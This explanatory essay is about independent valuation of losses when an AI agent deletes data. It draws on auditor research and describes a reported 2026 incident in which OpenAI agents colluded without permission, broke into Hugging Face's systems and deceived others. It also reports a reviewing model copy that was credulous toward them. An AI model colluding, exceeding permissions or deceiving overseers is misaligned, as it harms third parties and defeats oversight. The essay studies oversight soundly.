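A record made before a deletion can be wrong or incomplete, so someone may still have to decide afterwards what the company lost. The operator and the manufacturer both have money at stake, which is a good reason to ask an outsider. But an outsider can be independent in some ways and dependent in others. Five questions help to sort this out:

- Who selects the reviewer?
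- Who pays?
- What can the reviewer see?
- Who can change the report?
- What happens to a reviewer whose findings are unwelcome?

A consultant hired by the storage operator might see every log and write freely, but know that the operator would not hire them again if they estimated a high loss.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much such arrangements matter. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily had to submit a yearly audit from a private firm that they chose and paid. An audit firm could not work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit on average, less than proper measurements usually cost, so some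 auditors probably skipped some of them.

The researchers randomly put about half of the study's 473 factories under a new system. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

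Late in the second year, engineers repeated readings at a sample of factories in both groups. Under the old system, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. Such false readings were about 80 per cent less common under the new system. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people. The factories under the new system also reduced their pollution.

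Some false reporting continued. For one air pollutant, auditors under the new system reported 39 per cent of readings as just below the limit, while the engineers found only 14 per cent in that range.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and auditors known to be lenient would still attract customers if factories could choose their own auditors.

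An engineer can check a chimney measurement by returning ten days later and measuring again. A reviewer estimating the value of lost options needs a different kind of check, because nobody can inspect an archive again after it has been deleted.

### Bias that reviewers do not notice

An auditor who invents a reading knows that it is false, but reviewers can also favour a client without realising it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* points out that the organisations financial auditors examine also hire and pay them, and can fire them. The American accounting profession maintains that its members can still be independent enough for others to rely on their work.

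Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, are more doubtful. Their theory of "moral seduction" explains why professionals often don't know how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that ties to an interested party easily swayed people's judgments, even when those people had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgments were consistent with their public ones, which suggests they believed what they said.

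The critic Nelson argued that people should trust the auditing profession and collect more data before reforming it. In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006), Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform.

The Gujarat experiment supports reform, since new incentives made the same auditors report more truthfully. But pollution readings come from instruments, and much of the false reporting there was probably fabricated. Estimating the probability that an archive will be used takes judgment, which leaves more room for sincere bias. Paying reviewers for accuracy may correct this bias less well than it deters fabrication. Keeping them from learning who would benefit from a low estimate may work better.

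### How aviation separates causes from blame

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which sets international rules for investigating air accidents, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents. Investigators do not assign blame or liability.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board lets airlines and manufacturers send engineers who know the equipment to its investigations, but not their lawyers or insurers. The board reaches its own conclusions. Federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so a mechanic who made a mistake has less to fear from being candid. The parties to a lawsuit can still use the facts the board's investigators collected.

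This separation is harder for a lost option, because the reviewers' estimate is the figure the manufacturer would want to claim. The reviewers can at least finish valuing the option before anyone decides who was at fault. The order may matter, since pairs in Babcock's bargaining experiment settled more often when they learned their roles late.

### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart worked together without permission and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Their report is a good test of the five questions.

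In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they took no payment from OpenAI. They did accept free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the evidence.

OpenAI first gave the outside researchers two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. It shared about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, and nine of its own researchers answered questions in some depth. The outside researchers began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in, and received a much broader set only on the third visit. Cotra said they learned some of the most important things on their last day, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI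 said it had also closed to its own researchers.

OpenAI chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or the full extent of the damage to security. They also did not cover what Hugging Face or anyone else had lost, so the investigation would not have valued a foreclosed option even if there had been one.

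OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the investigation. For example, it limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, down from over 100 in the private version. It also suggested changes, and the researchers edited the structure, emphasis and tone in response. As a safeguard, the researchers state at the start of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

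In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. This concern affected their judgment calls during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing it, but if the research on auditors is right, they may not be able to tell how much it affected them. Turning down a fee does not remove this pressure, because a reviewer who needs access can still lose it.

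Critics objected to the terms. The Indian Express quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, as saying that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened. He thought the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems probably mattered more. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, pointed out that outsiders can examine nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also have trade secrets. OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers, supported publication and set an important precedent.

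Some later arrangements give outsiders more time, but companies still control much of what those outsiders see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the terms for four organisations that OpenAI named as assessors in November 2026. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so the magazine has an interest of its own.

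| Assessor | Published terms |
|---|---|
| METR | "Agreed access", with a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Four months inside OpenAI, which selects the staff it can interview and can withhold information on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
| Transluce | Only models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, which nobody has defined |

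Anthropic has promised its outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's. The first evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic will pay directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already run a joint business group. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that such reviewers should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's arrangement therefore looks stronger on access than on financial independence.

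### Using another copy of the model as a reviewer

The transcripts from the OpenAI incident were too long for three people to read in six days, so the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. About 5 per cent of the agents involved in the incident were instances of the same model.

The model made ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft figure. It also tended to accept the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The researchers asked for a second review, which suggested that the first may have made the conduct sound too concerning, partly because other agents had approved the conduct. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous". The researchers found no specific evidence that the model had lied to them, but could not rule it out.

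A company might similarly ask a second copy of its storage agent to estimate the value of the deleted archive. Starting the copy in a new conversation should reduce self-attribution bias, but not if someone pastes the agent's justification into it. The company should therefore give the copy the commands, their results and the surviving evidence first, and share the agent's reasoning only after the copy has given its estimate.

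A new conversation does not change what the model learned in training. Suppose the model overlooks the fault detector 60 per cent of the time. Two independent reviewers with the same failure rate would both overlook it 36 per cent of the time. Two copies of the model could both overlook it nearly 60 per cent of the time if they do so for the same reason, perhaps because the folder's name suggests routine maintenance. Agreement between copies is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing.

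A model from another developer would probably share fewer blind spots with the agent, though it may have been trained on much of the same text. A model from either the same developer or another can help search a long log. A person should then check a random sample of what the model dismissed as well as what it flagged, because a reviewer that accepts the agent's explanations too easily does most of its harm by dismissing things it should have flagged.

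### A procedure for valuing a lost option

The following procedure combines these precautions. Nobody appears to have tested it as a whole on options that an AI agent has closed.

1. **Preserve the evidence.** The operator saves the action log, the agent's full conversation, the surviving file lists and any backups due to expire. The developer keeps the version of the model that acted.
2. **Search for options.** Reviewers list possible uses of the archive before they hear from the developer or the operator.
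3. **Value the archive blind.** They estimate r, u and g for a mixture of deleted and surviving folders, without knowing which are which or who deleted anything.
4. **Collect separate estimates.** Each reviewer writes down figures and reasons before any discussion.
5. **Hear the reply.** The developer, the operator and the manufacturer can then challenge the figures, and the reviewers record what they change and why.

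Preserving evidence has to come first because ordinary repairs can destroy it. Two days before the agents in the OpenAI case set up their main message board, the company replaced a compromised system, which erased the messages agents had left on it. The company had a good reason to replace the system, but outsiders could no longer read those messages. A company can often copy the old system before replacing it.

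Reviewers search for possible uses before seeing the developer's account, which would draw their attention to some uses and away from others. A reviewer who first reads that the folder held "legacy data" may never think of using it to detect machine faults. Reviewers should also see the manufacturer's claim only after the search, since the phrase "our future fault detector" is just as suggestive. During the search, they can still ask engineers neutral questions, such as what the recordings contained.

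Suppose the reviewers in a blind valuation receive files on 12 folders, two of which have been deleted. They could easily spot those two if the other ten came with sample recordings, so each file should contain only the kinds of evidence that survive for the deleted folders, such as sizes, dates and lists of sensors. Someone with no stake in the result should prepare the files, using only documents from before the deletion. The reviewers value every folder as of the same date.

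The surviving folders also partly replace the repeated readings in Gujarat. After the reviewers submit their figures, engineers can open those ten folders and examine them thoroughly. If the reviewers' average was $6,000 and the engineers' is $9,000, the reviewers probably undervalued the deleted folders too. Raising a $24,000 estimate by the same proportion would give $36,000. With only ten folders, one valuable find could account for the whole gap, so a company should combine the results of many reviews before making this correction.

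Separate estimates keep one confident reviewer from deciding the result, and show where people disagree:

| Reviewer | r | u | g | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.15 | $200,000 | $24,000 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.05 | $200,000 | $8,000 |
| Third | 0.7 | 0.15 | $220,000 | $23,100 |

Nearly all of the disagreement is about u. The reviewers can compare their reasons for their estimates of it, and may find that the second reviewer had heard of several similar archives that nobody used. They should publish their original estimates as well as any later ones. Averaging the estimates reduces errors that differ between reviewers, but not errors they all make.

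The reply matters because the people involved often know things that outsiders don't. The first reviewer's estimate falls to $14,400 if the operator produces a genuine quotation showing that g was $120,000, but stays at $24,000 if the operator merely repeats that the data had no business value. The reviewers should also show the reply to the manufacturer, which may know that the quotation was for a different type of sensor.

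### Objections to outside review

Having three reviewers each spend four hours on a loss at $100 an hour costs $1,200, and preparing the files might cost another $800. A total of $2,000 is reasonable for a disputed loss of $24,000 but not for one of $800. For small losses, a company could review a random sample. If agents delete 100 minor folders a year and reviewers examine five of them, the reviews cost $10,000, or $100 per deletion. An operator who doesn't know which five the reviewers will examine has a reason to describe all 100 honestly.

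*Outsiders lack local knowledge.* The OpenAI investigation supports this objection, since the researchers' understanding of the incident changed greatly between visits. Reviewers need access to people who know the system and enough time to learn from them. As in aviation, engineers from the companies involved can explain the equipment without writing the conclusions. An operator who refuses this help should not be able to dismiss the result later as uninformed.

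*Companies will win the reviewers over.* A limit on repeat business did not prevent this in Gujarat. It would be safer for someone outside the dispute to pick reviewers at random and pay them a fixed fee from a shared fund. This requires a pool of qualified reviewers, but too few people may understand both AI agents and the manufacturer's business. An insurer should not run the pool alone, because it would save money by favouring reviewers who give low estimates.

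Reviewers can also overstate the loss. They usually know there is a dispute, which makes them prone to hindsight bias, and people asked to look for lost uses will find some. Mixing in surviving folders helps with both problems. If reviewers think of nine uses for every old folder, nine uses for the sensor archive are not unusual. But blinding won't work if the deletion has been in the news, or if the company is so small that everyone recognises the folder. Then the reviewers should say what they already knew, and readers should give the estimate less weight.

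### What the law requires

In the United States, most outside review of AI incidents is voluntary. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of Congress, has complained that developers do not even have to report incidents like the one at OpenAI, according to The Indian Express. He supports two bills on the subject, including one to create a framework for independent oversight. In September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers signed a White House accord that commits them to external auditors, but Tom's Guide notes that the accord is also voluntary.

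Some laws impose duties, but mostly for much larger harms. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain critical incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of some AI systems to report serious incidents, which include serious harm to property. Incident reports do not have to include an estimate of what an unused archive might have been worth.

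In Illinois, SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. If these audits check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, they are unlikely to cover the loss of an option. An auditor might find that a developer had broken a promise to test its agents for destructive behaviour, but would have no reason to look at one customer's deleted folder, let alone ask what it could have been used for. The audit might also not cover the operator that gave the agent permission.

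For now, a company that wants an independent valuation will usually have to require one in its contract with the operator. The contract should settle how the two companies will choose and pay the reviewers, what the operator must preserve, and who can edit the report. The companies can agree on these terms more easily before a deletion, when neither knows whether it will want a high or low estimate.
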